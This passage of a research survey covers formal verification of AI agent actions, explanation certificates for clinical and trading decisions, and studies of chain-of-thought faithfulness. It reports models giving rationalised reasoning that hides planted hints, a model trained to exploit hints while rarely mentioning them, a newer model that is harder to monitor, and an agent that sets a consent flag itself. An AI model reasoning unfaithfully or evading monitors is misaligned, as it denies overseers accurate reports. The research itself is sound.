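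An action can satisfy the Lean policy and still violate the written one. Sankar and colleagues had the largest of the five models judge all the agents' conduct, including its own, against the original text. It objected to 9.7% of the conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it, although the Lean policy allowed every action in the second group. Some of the remaining objections were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that nobody had formalised or customer confirmations that the system had recorded incorrectly. Two of the Lean rules were also stricter than the written policy, and 164 of the blocked actions broke only those rules.

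### Why "reasonable" resists formalisation

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, because drivers know exactly what it forbids before they set out. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because a court decides what counts as reasonable care only when it examines how someone drove.

A program can check whether an order exceeds a $1 million threshold, but the Market Access Rule also requires the threshold to be "appropriate", which depends on the firm's customers, its other positions and the state of the market. A limit of 10% might be too loose for a thinly traded share on a volatile day and needlessly strict for a government bond. The firm could add separate limits for such cases, but it cannot list every circumstance that a regulator might later consider relevant. It can formalise its own judgement of what is appropriate, and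 the certificate then shows that an order complies with that judgement, but the chief executive still has to vouch for the judgement itself.

Many legal duties combine a mechanical check with a human judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Software can count the days, but a person has to judge whether a conflict is "material". If software checks only whether a disclosure mentions a conflict, it may certify compliance that nobody has assessed. A better design would record the judgment as an input assumption, with the name of the person who made it, and prove the rest.

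The firm therefore has to sort its conditions into those that software can decide and those that need judgment. Rhodes tested whether language models can do this by having four models from three companies label 832 conditions. Some came from clear-cut examples and others from the AI Act, guidance by the US brokerage regulator FINRA, and the rules of a credit agent already in use. Rhodes measured the models' agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

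Agreement was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear-cut examples, but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the 231 conditions from regulatory texts. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as checkable by software, while Llama-3.1 classified 145 as checkable. On the credit agent's 73 rules, GPT-4o classified more as checkable than Llama did, 62 compared with 48. Choosing the more cautious model would not solve the problem, because which model is more cautious depends on the text.

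On the credit agent's rules, all the models tended to make the more dangerous mistake of treating a matter of judgment as checkable. GPT-4o did so for 71% of the conditions that needed judgment. One rule forbids the agent from setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true unless the customer has explicitly consented. The agent fills in this field itself, so a program that reads it confirms only that the agent claims to have consent, even though the check looks like a simple lookup.

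The models in the main experiment are old, but a newer reasoning model wrongly treated a larger share of such conditions, 92%, as checkable. The evidence is also limited because the credit agent's rules include only 24 conditions that need judgment, and a language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory texts. But the models also disagreed on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted.

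More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. When Rhodes gave the models a decision procedure and worked examples, they agreed more often on the regulatory texts. But when they agreed only after getting these instructions, their shared answer was right just 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% when they had agreed without them. The newly agreed conditions were harder, which explains some of the gap, but Rhodes also found that replacing the worked examples with equally good ones changed which disagreements the models resolved.

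Rhodes instead proposes writing the check and testing how it behaves. The check must use information that the agent cannot alter, and it must give the same result when software rewords the record. For the credit agent, this procedure wrongly accepted three conditions, compared with seven when all four models had to agree. But it settled only 27% of the conditions automatically, down from 56% when the models had to agree, so people or language models would have to judge many more.

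### How a failed proof becomes a readable reason

When the gateway blocks an order, Lean's error message is of little use to a trader. A readable reason has to name the facts and rules that conflict and leave out the rest. Suppose the running-total policy is one of several, and the gateway's software starts with this list for the $700,000 order:

- The day's earlier orders come to $600,000.
- This order adds $700,000.
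- The day's total may not exceed $1,000,000.
- The firm may not buy shares on its restricted list.
- The price must be within 5% of the last trade.

These statements cannot all hold if the order is sent. The software removes them one at a time and checks whether the conflict remains. It remains when either the restricted list or the price rule is removed, so neither is part of the conflict. Removing any of the other three statements ends the conflict, so the software keeps all three. Together they require 1,300,000 ≤ 1,000,000. A template can turn them into a sentence: "We blocked this order because it would bring today's total to $1.3 million, and the limit is $1 million."

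A *minimal infeasible subset* is a set of statements that conflict, but would stop conflicting if any one were removed. Finding one resembles the search for an abductive explanation, in which software removes features one at a time. In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) applies this method to satellites that photograph the Earth. Customers order images, and a scheduler decides which satellite takes each one and when it sends the data to a ground station. To explain a rejection, the software forces the rejected order into the schedule and looks for a minimal infeasible subset. Each constraint has a label that an operator can understand, such as "storage" or "downlink". If the order was feasible but less valuable than others, the software instead lists the orders it would have displaced and the value lost.

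Khan tested the method on ten orders, seven of which were impossible. The explanations cited 15 constraints, and a solver confirmed that every one was necessary. Correcting the problems identified in the explanations made all seven possible. Khan also built a post-hoc explainer that inspected the finished schedule without using the solver's constraints. It named an irrelevant cause for two of the seven orders. For three others, it gave only one of two joint causes. Two satellites could not reach the ground station and the third lacked storage space, but the explainer mentioned only the ground station.

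Khan considers incomplete explanations of this kind the more serious failure, because an operator might make a correction that has no effect. Here, solving either problem would have made the orders possible, so the operator would only have missed the option of freeing some storage, which might have been cheaper. The study used a single small example designed to produce such conflicts, and no operators took part. Larger schedules take longer to explain. With 200 orders, each explanation took about 11 seconds. That would be too slow for a trading desk with complicated, interlocking limits, though a single limit needs almost no search.

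A reason is more useful if it comes with a way to comply. LeanGuard can produce a counterfactual explanation by searching for a small change to a blocked action and proving that the policy would allow the changed version. In the trading example, it could reduce the order from $700,000 to $400,000, which brings the day's total to exactly $1 million. When Sankar and colleagues applied the search to 252 actions that LeanGuard had blocked because of a wrong value, it found a proved correction for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. They ran it only after the tests, so the agents never received the corrections. During the tests, some agents received the rule they had broken and a plain-language hint, whose wording Lean does not verify. These agents later completed 9.1% of their blocked actions properly, compared with 5.5% for agents told only that the action had not gone through.

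Rashie and Rashi propose a different method called back-translation. Software finds the line of Lean code where the proof failed, and a specially trained language model turns it into an explanation in English. They describe the result as a direct translation of the constraint that caused the refusal. But they report no test of it, and no step in the design compares the English with the proof. The proof attempt may also have stopped at that line because the search was weak, rather than because the order broke a rule.

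The paper proposes using the same method for the adverse-action notices that American lenders send to refused applicants. This would work only if the gateway's rule caused the refusal. If a lending agent refuses an applicant for other reasons, the gateway has no failed proof to translate.

Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), of J.P. Morgan, add the missing comparison in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*. They trained one small neural network to turn a certificate into English and another to reconstruct the certificate from the English alone. An ordinary program then compares the reconstruction with the original. If the text mentions a step that isn't in the certificate, the step should also appear in the reconstruction, where the program will detect it. The first network can copy step names directly from the certificate, which makes misspelled or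 invented names less likely.

The certificates concerned financial compliance procedures, with steps such as identity verification and sanctions screening. With the small networks, 90.0% of 420 explanations led to a reconstruction with no wrong facts. When large language models did both tasks instead, the best of 16 combinations reached 76.1%. The comparison favours the small networks, because the software could try up to 37 versions of an explanation and keep the one whose reconstruction preserved the most facts. With a single setting, the networks reached only 61.7%. They reached 82.4% on sentence patterns absent from their training data.

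The method can also reject a good explanation, since the second network made mistakes on 3.6% of the correct reference texts. Among the 42 failures, the most common problem was a step in the wrong role, such as a starting point described as a later stage. Rodriguez and colleagues also had to exclude one type of certificate because the network could not reliably copy numbers. This is a serious problem for trading limits, where a wrong digit would make the reason false.

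An explanation can pass the comparison and still be incomplete, because the main score counts only wrong facts in the reconstruction. A text could leave out the earlier $600,000 order and still pass, and the trader would not understand why the gateway blocked a $700,000 order. For a small set of numerical limits, a fixed template is safer, because software can copy the figures directly from the certificate. But Rodriguez and colleagues point out that someone must write a new template for every new kind of certificate, so their method makes more sense for a bank with many complicated procedures.

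The reason for blocking an order does not explain why the agent proposed it. The gateway works without that information, so if an approved order loses money, its certificate shows only that the order met the formalised limits.

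## A clinical answer checked claim by claim against its sources

A trading gateway can take its figures from the firm's own records, but a language model answering a medical question produces sentences, and something has to judge whether the sources support them before any proof can begin. Koomullil has a model make that judgement and proves only what follows from it.

In his example, a 62-year-old patient has severe kidney disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. A doctor asks whether the patient can take one of the newer blood thinners. The system searches guidelines, the patient's chart and drug databases, then recommends apixaban and reports 95% support for its answer. But the answer claims that the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is within the drug's range. The patient's value is 22 mL per minute, and the label the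 system retrieved requires at least 25 for the standard dose. The 95% score doesn't show this contradiction because it counts only support.

The case is an illustration and involves no real patient or working system. Koomullil describes the clinical numbers as placeholders, so the limit of 25 is not medical guidance. He works for a company, and commercial users of his code need a licence from him, which gives him an interest in the method's success.

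### From an answer to a certificate

The method has five steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, each with a weight for its importance.
2. A model compares each claim with the retrieved passages. It gives three scores that add up to 1, for how far a passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.
3. Software takes the claim's highest support score and its highest contradiction score. Depending on which of them reach a threshold, it labels the claim supported, contradicted, both or neither.
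4. Software adds up the weights under each label. It releases the answer only if enough of the total weight is supported and little enough is contradicted.
5. Lean checks the labels, the sums and the comparison with the limits.

If *S*, *C* and *B* are the shares of the weight labelled supported, contradicted and both, the rule in step 4 is

release the answer if and only if *S* ≥ *s* and *C* + *B* ≤ *c*

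where *s* and *c* are limits chosen in advance. Suppose *s* is 90%, *c* is 5% and the threshold for each label is 0.5. A short answer about the patient might contain these four claims, with invented weights and scores:

| Claim | Weight | Highest support | Highest contradiction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has atrial fibrillation | 4 | 0.97 | 0.01 | Supported |
| Guidelines recommend apixaban for this condition | 3 | 0.94 | 0.03 | Supported |
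| Patients take apixaban twice a day | 2 | 0.91 | 0.02 | Supported |
| A clearance of 22 is within the range on the label | 1 | 0.08 | 0.89 | Contradicted |

The supported claims have 9/10 of the weight, so the answer meets the 90% limit, and a rule based only on support would release it. The contradicted claim has 1/10 of the weight, which exceeds the 5% limit (100 × 1 > 5 × 10), so the software blocks the answer. If an outdated label among the sources had also supported that claim with a score of 0.7, the claim would be labelled "both" and the software would still block the answer.

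Now suppose the model misjudges the label and gives a contradiction score of 0.45. The kidney claim becomes "neither", the contradicted share falls to zero, and the software releases the answer. Lean accepts this certificate too, because the sums are correct for the scores it received.

The limit can also let through a contradiction that the model has detected. In the version of the case with 95% support, the kidney claim can have at most 5% of the weight, so a 5% limit would not block the answer. Koomullil's detailed version has 12 claims, with 92% of the weight supported and 8% contradicted, so the same limit blocks the answer. A limit of zero would block any answer with a contradicted claim. Koomullil also proposes attaching a summary of these shares to every answer so that each user can apply a stricter policy. His sample policy for clinical use allows only 1% contradicted weight.

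### What Lean proves and what it takes as given

| Step | Who or what does it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the documents | The operator and search software | Input assumption |
| Splitting the answer and weighting the claims | A language model | Input assumption |
| Scoring claims against passages | A language model | Input assumption |
| Turning scores into labels | A fixed rule | Proved |
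| Adding the weights and applying the limits | A fixed rule | Proved |

The theorem is that any answer the software releases has a contradicted share within the limit. Its proof is very short because the certificate defines a released answer as one that meets both limits.

A model could leave out the kidney claim, by mistake or on purpose, when it splits the answer into claims. To guard against this, the certificate requires that the claims, joined together and put into a standard form, match the answer in the same form. Koomullil acknowledges that this makes omissions harder but not impossible.

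His full collection has 22 types of certificate, which check other parts of a system as well. Five assumptions remain that no mathematical proof can remove:

- The model's support and contradiction scores are correct.
- The separate claims together say what the answer says.
- The lists of rewordings that keep a text's meaning, and of edits that change it, are correct.
- When a model reports its confidence in a step of its reasoning, the step is at least that likely to be correct.
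- When a system asks a model the same question several times, the answers are independent samples.

The certificate for the clinical answer relies on the first two assumptions. Koomullil wants operators to keep evidence for each assumption they use. For the first, they would compare the model's scores with expert judgements on documents from the same field, monthly and whenever the model or the documents change. Without such evidence, he does not consider a system auditable, even if all its certificates pass Lean's checks.

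Besides these five, the trusted base includes the weights, the limits and the documents, which must also be right. They don't appear in Lean's list of assumptions because they enter the certificate as ordinary data. Koomullil points out that an answer checked against propaganda can be very well supported.

### Releasing part of a blocked answer

Blocking a long answer because of one bad claim may discard useful information. Koomullil therefore defines the largest part of an answer that can be released as the set of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies every condition. One condition is that each claim in the set is supported. Others can link claims, for example by allowing a drug recommendation only if the claim about the patient's allergies is supported.

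In another invented example, an answer contains a diagnosis, a drug, a dose frequency, an allergy check and a follow-up schedule. The sources contradict the allergy check and do not settle the follow-up schedule. The software removes both, and then removes the drug because it depends on the allergy check. It keeps the diagnosis and the dose frequency, so the answer gives a dose frequency without naming the drug. Someone should have added a condition linking the dose frequency to the drug, but the certificate is valid without it.

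Koomullil's example ends with a new warning that standard dosing is outside the label for the patient with kidney disease and that the patient needs a lower dose or a different drug. Removing claims cannot produce this warning. A model would have to write it, and the system would have to check it as a new claim.

### A test on general questions

Koomullil has not tested the method on clinical answers. His main pilot used HotpotQA, a public set of general questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. One language model wrote answers of one to three sentences from the correct passages, another split them into claims, and GPT-5 scored the claims. GPT-5 had altered one claim in each of 300 answers, for instance by negating it. The pilot kept only the 264 that a majority of a three-model panel judged to contradict the sources. It also used 203 unaltered answers to see how many the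 method would wrongly block.

| Method | Altered answers blocked | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate's rule, at least 50% supported | 100% | 6.4% |
| Certificate's rule, at least 90% supported | 100% | 22.7% |
| Contradiction scores alone | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Similarity between answer and passages | 100% | 26.6% |
| Agreement among five generated answers | 29.2% | 26.1% |

The similarity method's figure comes from the setting that produced the fewest false blocks while still catching every altered answer. Koomullil emphasises that the certificate's rule caught them all with far fewer false blocks, but that advantage nearly disappears at the 90% support limit, which he labels as the registered setting in his results. The simple check of contradiction scores is also a stronger competitor than similarity. It missed about six altered answers but wrongly blocked about four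 fewer unaltered ones.

The model's ability to recognise contradictions explains most of the result. An ordinary program applying the same rule to the same scores would have blocked the same answers, even without a proof.

The test was probably easier than a clinical one. GPT-5 wrote the contradictions, was on the panel that approved them and then looked for them, so the test may have left out contradictions that GPT-5 tends to overlook. The answers were also short enough that a single claim would usually have more than 5% of the weight, so the test rarely included the problem in the apixaban case, a small but dangerous error in a long answer.

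Koomullil also revised the test over several versions. He had registered six hypotheses in advance, but rewrote three after earlier rounds showed that they could not be met. One of the three had predicted that the similarity method would never catch more than 30% of the altered answers, but at some settings the method caught all of them. He reports these changes openly. All six hypotheses passed in the final version, but that result is weaker evidence than it would have been if the hypotheses had stayed fixed.

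### Whether a rewording changes what the system finds

The clinical system can detect the contradiction only if it retrieves the label. Many search systems turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and retrieve the documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's, so a doctor who words the question differently may get different documents.

Koomullil's certificate for this problem starts from a list of rewordings of the question. If the vectors have length 1 and a rewording moves the question's vector by a distance *r*, no document's similarity score can change by more than *r*. In the clinical example, the largest distance among the 50 rewordings is about 0.118. A document with a score of 0.84 would therefore stay above a cut-off of 0.70 for all 50. The guarantee does not cover rewordings outside the list.

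A system that gave every text the same vector would have an *r* of 0 and be useless. A second condition therefore requires edits that change the meaning to move the vector further than rewordings that keep it:

(smallest distance for a changed meaning)² − (largest distance for a rewording)² > 0

In the example, this is 0.19 − 0.014 = 0.176, so the condition holds.

Koomullil tested the condition with two programs that produce such vectors. For each of 209 short HotpotQA questions, GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 edits that changed the meaning, and three models checked them. The condition held for 30% of the questions with one program and 20% with the other, below the targets of 80% and 60%. Adding "not" to a short question changes its meaning but few of its words, while a faithful rewording may replace most of them. For 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens (words or parts of words), the condition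 held for 100% and 98%.

Even for the paragraphs, 63% of rewordings changed the ten retrieved documents with one program and 73% did with the other, and the certificate was poor at predicting which rewordings would change them. The doctor's question about apixaban is a single sentence, so the results for short questions may apply to it better.

### Stopping the prescription

As a second safeguard in the clinical example, a small program checks that the patient's creatinine clearance is at least 25 before the system can order apixaban at the standard dose. The patient's clearance is 22, so the program blocks the order and refers it to a person.

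Koomullil's file-system test compared checks of this kind with a list of forbidden patterns. He had planned to trick an AI agent into unsafe behaviour with malicious instructions, but the agent refused more than 95% of the time, so he inserted 18 unsafe actions himself, such as reading a password file or deleting someone else's documents. The checks blocked 12, short of his 95% target, and the list blocked five.

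Five of the six unsafe actions that the checks let through were deletions within a permitted limit of five, and the checks blocked the sixth deletion in that series. The other action moved a recent file, and nobody had written a condition limiting moves by file age. Koomullil argues that the checks stopped 12 of the 13 actions that a condition was meant to cover. That describes the software fairly, but the operator needs to know how many unsafe actions will get through, including those that nobody thought to forbid.

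The test was also small, covering five tasks instead of the planned 30. The checks allowed all six harmless file changes, but with so few cases the true rate of false blocks could be as high as 46%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

### Two valid certificates for the same patent

The approach began with patents. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system that estimates how closely a product matches a patent claim. A model splits the claim into parts and scores each against the product's documentation. Lean checks the weighted average of these scores, in which a part counts as zero if a part it depends on scores too low. The proofs for this calculation are complete, but those for the system's other legal analyses are mostly sketches.

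A three-part example has weights of 0.3, 1 and 2 and scores of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.82. The coverage is (0.27 + 0.87 + 1.64) / 3.3, or about 84%. Each part depends on the one before it, which must score at least 0.65. If the second score fell to 0.58, the third part would count as zero and the coverage would fall to about 26%.

The paper's main case is a fictional patent claim for a computer memory module, with 15 parts and two disputed terms. The product's coverage is 82.3% under a broad reading of the terms and 53.3% under a narrow one. The threshold for a match is 70%, so the product matches the claim only under the broad reading. Lean accepts a certificate for each reading. A court would have to decide which reading is right, and the weights have not been validated against real verdicts.

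### What the proof adds when a model supplies the premises

Koomullil compares his system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures someone types in. He accepts that correct calculations on biased scores will "certify incorrect conclusions with mathematical precision", but answers that the certificate makes the dependence on the model visible and open to audit. A reader can find the scores behind a conclusion, evaluate them separately and reject the certificate if the scores are unconvincing. A single confidence figure such as "95% support" does not allow this.

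Automated fact-checkers often lack such a record. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking and found that these systems usually give a verdict without a separate, checkable statement of which document settled the question and what would have changed the result. The systems routinely produce justifications, but nobody has stated a formal criterion for when the evidence entails one.

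A certificate with a score for every claim and passage would supply part of this record. In the HotpotQA pilot, however, scoring each passage separately wrongly blocked 35% of the unaltered answers, because no single passage supported claims that combined several facts. Koomullil reduced this to 6.4% by giving the model all the passages at once. The score from this method does not show which passage settled the claim, so the more accurate version is harder to audit. Neither version shows why the first model recommended the drug, since the certificate only compares that model's answer with the sources.

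An ordinary log could also record the claims, scores and weights, and an auditor could add up the weights again in a spreadsheet. Lean makes the record hard to falsify. Software cannot report a contradicted share of zero if the labels in the certificate show otherwise, and it cannot hide a named assumption. The benefit is modest for a sum of four weights but grows when a calculation has many dependent parts, as in the patent system. Checking a certificate typically takes less than a tenth of a second. Koomullil roughly estimates that producing one could cost 5 to 20 times as much as the unchecked answer, mostly because of the extra calls to models.

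The proof is more useful when it replaces some of the model's judgement. In the apixaban example, the kidney claim is checked twice. To check the answer, a model reads the label and gives the claim a contradiction score of 0.89. To check the prescription, a program compares the patient's value, 22, with the label's limit, 25. The second check still depends on someone having copied both numbers correctly, but a pharmacist can look them up. To check the score of 0.89, the pharmacist would have to read the label and judge the claim again.

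## Reasons that a language model gives for its own verdict

An operator can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and the reply usually reads well. Suppose the bank replaces its inequality with a language model that reads the lending rule and each applicant's file. The model refuses the applicant whose debt payments come to 46% of her income and writes, "We do not lend above 43%." The bank can test whether the refusal came from that rule by changing 43% to 50% in the model's instructions and submitting the same file again. If the model still refuses, the stated limit did not determine the verdict.

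### Verdicts that survive without the rule

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on five language models. Each case consisted of a rule, a description of what someone had done, and a label marking whether this complied. The cases came from 20 fields, including data protection, money laundering and the policies of online platforms. The researchers kept the description fixed and either deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another field, or negated it by changing "must" to "must not" and "shall" to "shall not". The table shows how often each change altered the verdict, and how accurate the models were with the original rule and with no rule.

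| Model | Deleted | Swapped | Negated | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

The first four models were correct about 90% of the time, with or without the rule. A vendor could therefore report high accuracy for a system that barely uses the rules its customer supplies. Llama Guard, a safety classifier built for 14 fixed categories of harmful content, answered "compliant" almost every time in this unfamiliar task.

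A verdict that stays the same when the rule text is deleted may still be correct, because the description may reveal the answer or the model may have learned the rule in training. But such a model is risky when the rule is new or specific to one firm, because it may keep applying what it learned. Negation is a harder test, since reversing an obligation should reverse many verdicts. However, the prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so the altered words may sometimes have been missing.

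Sadhu and colleagues also examined the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it, between 94 and 187 for each of the four general-purpose models. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of these verdicts, which they interpret as a sign that models follow the rule when it matters. This evidence is weak because they had selected cases in which removing the right rule changes the verdict, and a swap also removes it. They calculated that pairing verdicts at random would give changes in about 67% to 72% of these cases, and only one general-purpose model clearly exceeded its random rate.

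They propose running the three alterations as an audit before a firm deploys a compliance system. The firm doesn't need to know the correct answers to run the audit, but it should use cases like its own, because the rates vary with the data. On a set of questions about contracts, Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdict 32% of the time. A low rate is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the rule. Changing the bank's 43% to 50% is a more informative test, because the bank knows what the new verdict should be.

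All five models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. The models gave one-word answers in the main test, so it does not cover written reasons. In a further experiment, they had to copy the most relevant clause before giving a verdict. This did not significantly improve any model's accuracy on the cases where altering the rule had made no difference, and it lowered Qwen's accuracy on them by 2.8 percentage points. Sadhu and colleagues did not measure whether the verdicts then depended on the copied clause.

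### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasons

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps that precedes the answer. These steps may be a rationalisation, even though they look like a record of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, it internally combines something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size with separate features for addition. But when asked how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

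Researchers can rarely see a model's internal computation clearly, so in 2023 Turpin and colleagues introduced a known influence on the models' answers. In one test, they arranged the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

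Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed this into a standard experiment in 2025. Young repeated it on 12 models with openly available weights in *Lie to Me* (2026).

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
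4. A classifier checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In the original experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting hints during training, the models relied on them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young's 12 models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, far above its earlier 39%, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly. The type of hint also mattered:

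| Hint | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The low rate for the professor is a concern because the files a compliance model reads are much more likely to contain an expert's opinion than a stolen answer key.

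The result also depends on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Another method, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. A chain of thought can mention the professor and then present something else as the reason.

By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A customer who receives only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that an auditor could find in the full record.

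Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", and argues differently each time, it made at least one of the arguments to fit its answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

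### Measurements on newer models

Hint experiments become less informative as models improve, because newer models follow misleading hints less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore ask whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what it will do next. In one of their tasks, a model estimates whether a person earns more than $50,000 and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer about a similar person who differs in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. If *A* is their accuracy without the explanation and *B* their accuracy with it, the gain is

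(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that a model's stated reasons contain information about how it decides. They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings. But the substitutes still provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so an outsider who knew only the question and the answer could have supplied most of what the explanations contributed.

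Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader of the first explanation would not have suspected that sex affected the choice. In the income task, however, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in sex or race.

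The reasoning of more recent models is, in some respects, harder to rely on. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what the leading developers had published by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and less faithful in some scenarios. The model, released in September, is also better at controlling its chain of thought when instructed to. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits, but less in more powerful models.

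These figures aren't comparable, because each developer uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman recommend a set of tests for three different failures:

- The model settles on an answer first and the text justifies it afterwards. Planted hints can reveal this.
- Writing the text gives the model more computation, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can alter or remove steps and see whether the answer changes.
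- The wording carries hidden information. If a paraphrase with the same meaning makes the model perform worse, the exact words were doing something a reader can't see.

No leading developer publishes results for all three.

### Whether a chain of thought is evidence at all

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. To be faithful, they say, a chain of thought must have sound steps, the answer must depend on those steps, and the steps must disclose all the relevant causes. They doubt that current models can reliably meet the last requirement, because a model processes information along many parallel paths and a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences. If one path fails, another can often produce the same result, so deleting a step from the text may have no effect on the answer.

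A model's stated reasons can be useful even if they did not produce its verdict, when the reader can evaluate the whole argument independently. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but outputs a textbook medical argument for it. A doctor can check that argument and may rightly accept the diagnosis. Such reasons don't help an engineer who wants to repair the model, or an applicant who suspects she was rejected because of her nationality.

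Others reply that written reasoning becomes better evidence as tasks get harder. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its next word, so to solve a sufficiently hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them. A monitor that reads the text then has a good chance of seeing the results that matter. Researchers at Google DeepMind made this case in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The argument holds even if the text is incomplete, as long as the model could not have reached its answer without the content of the text.

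A model that does better on a task when it writes out its reasons may not need those particular reasons. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which models improved on some tasks when they could write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. The range of tasks that require a chain of thought is also shrinking. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can do far more without one than earlier models could.

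For compliance verdicts, the argument from difficulty often supports the sceptics. The general-purpose models in Sadhu and colleagues' study were right about 90% of the time with a one-word answer, so any reasons they had added in those cases might have played no part in reaching the verdict. Reasons deserve more weight when the verdict requires work such as following a chain of exceptions through a long contract, and the model fails without writing out the steps. An operator can check whether the model needs those steps by asking for the verdict alone.

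### Testing the recommendation instead of the reasons

One can also set the reasons aside and examine how the recommendation behaves. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a four-level method for doing this for two-option choices with no known right answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for university students.

1. Software asks the same question ten more times.
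2. It rewords the question without changing the decision, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking which is worse.
3. It narrows the question, for example to engineering students.
4. It widens the question or moves it to a related group, such as school pupils.

If the preference changes at either of the first two levels, the recommendation has "no warrant". If it first changes when the question becomes narrower, the warrant is "conditional", and the user should find out which narrower case applies. If it changes only at the last level, the warrant is "basic", and if it never changes, the warrant is "strong".

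On 100 everyday questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations had no warrant in 25 cases and strong warrant in 36. For the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 81 and 15. A model's stated confidence was a poor substitute for testing for warrant. Two models stated 100% confidence about whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets at a 100-person venue or 750 at a 1,000-person venue, but their answers changed when software repeated the question. For six of the seven models, people tended to agree more with each other on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant.

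Vardi and Sedoc call the record of these tests a "reliance certificate", but it is not a proof. It covers only the questions that someone asked, whereas a proved abductive explanation covers every input that shares the listed features. Vardi and Sedoc used eight narrower versions of each question. Even if those eight had been a random sample of all reasonable ones, finding no reversals among them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with reversals in up to 31% of the rest. They acknowledge that limited coverage can make the warrant look stronger than it is.

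The record also shows how stable a verdict is, not whether it is correct. A model that Vardi and Sedoc call "stubborn" could earn strong warrant for everything. Llama Guard would do well on such a test of compliance verdicts because it nearly always answers "compliant". An auditor therefore needs to test both that the verdict stays the same when someone rewords the case and that it changes when someone changes the rule or a decisive fact.

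### What a court or auditor may infer

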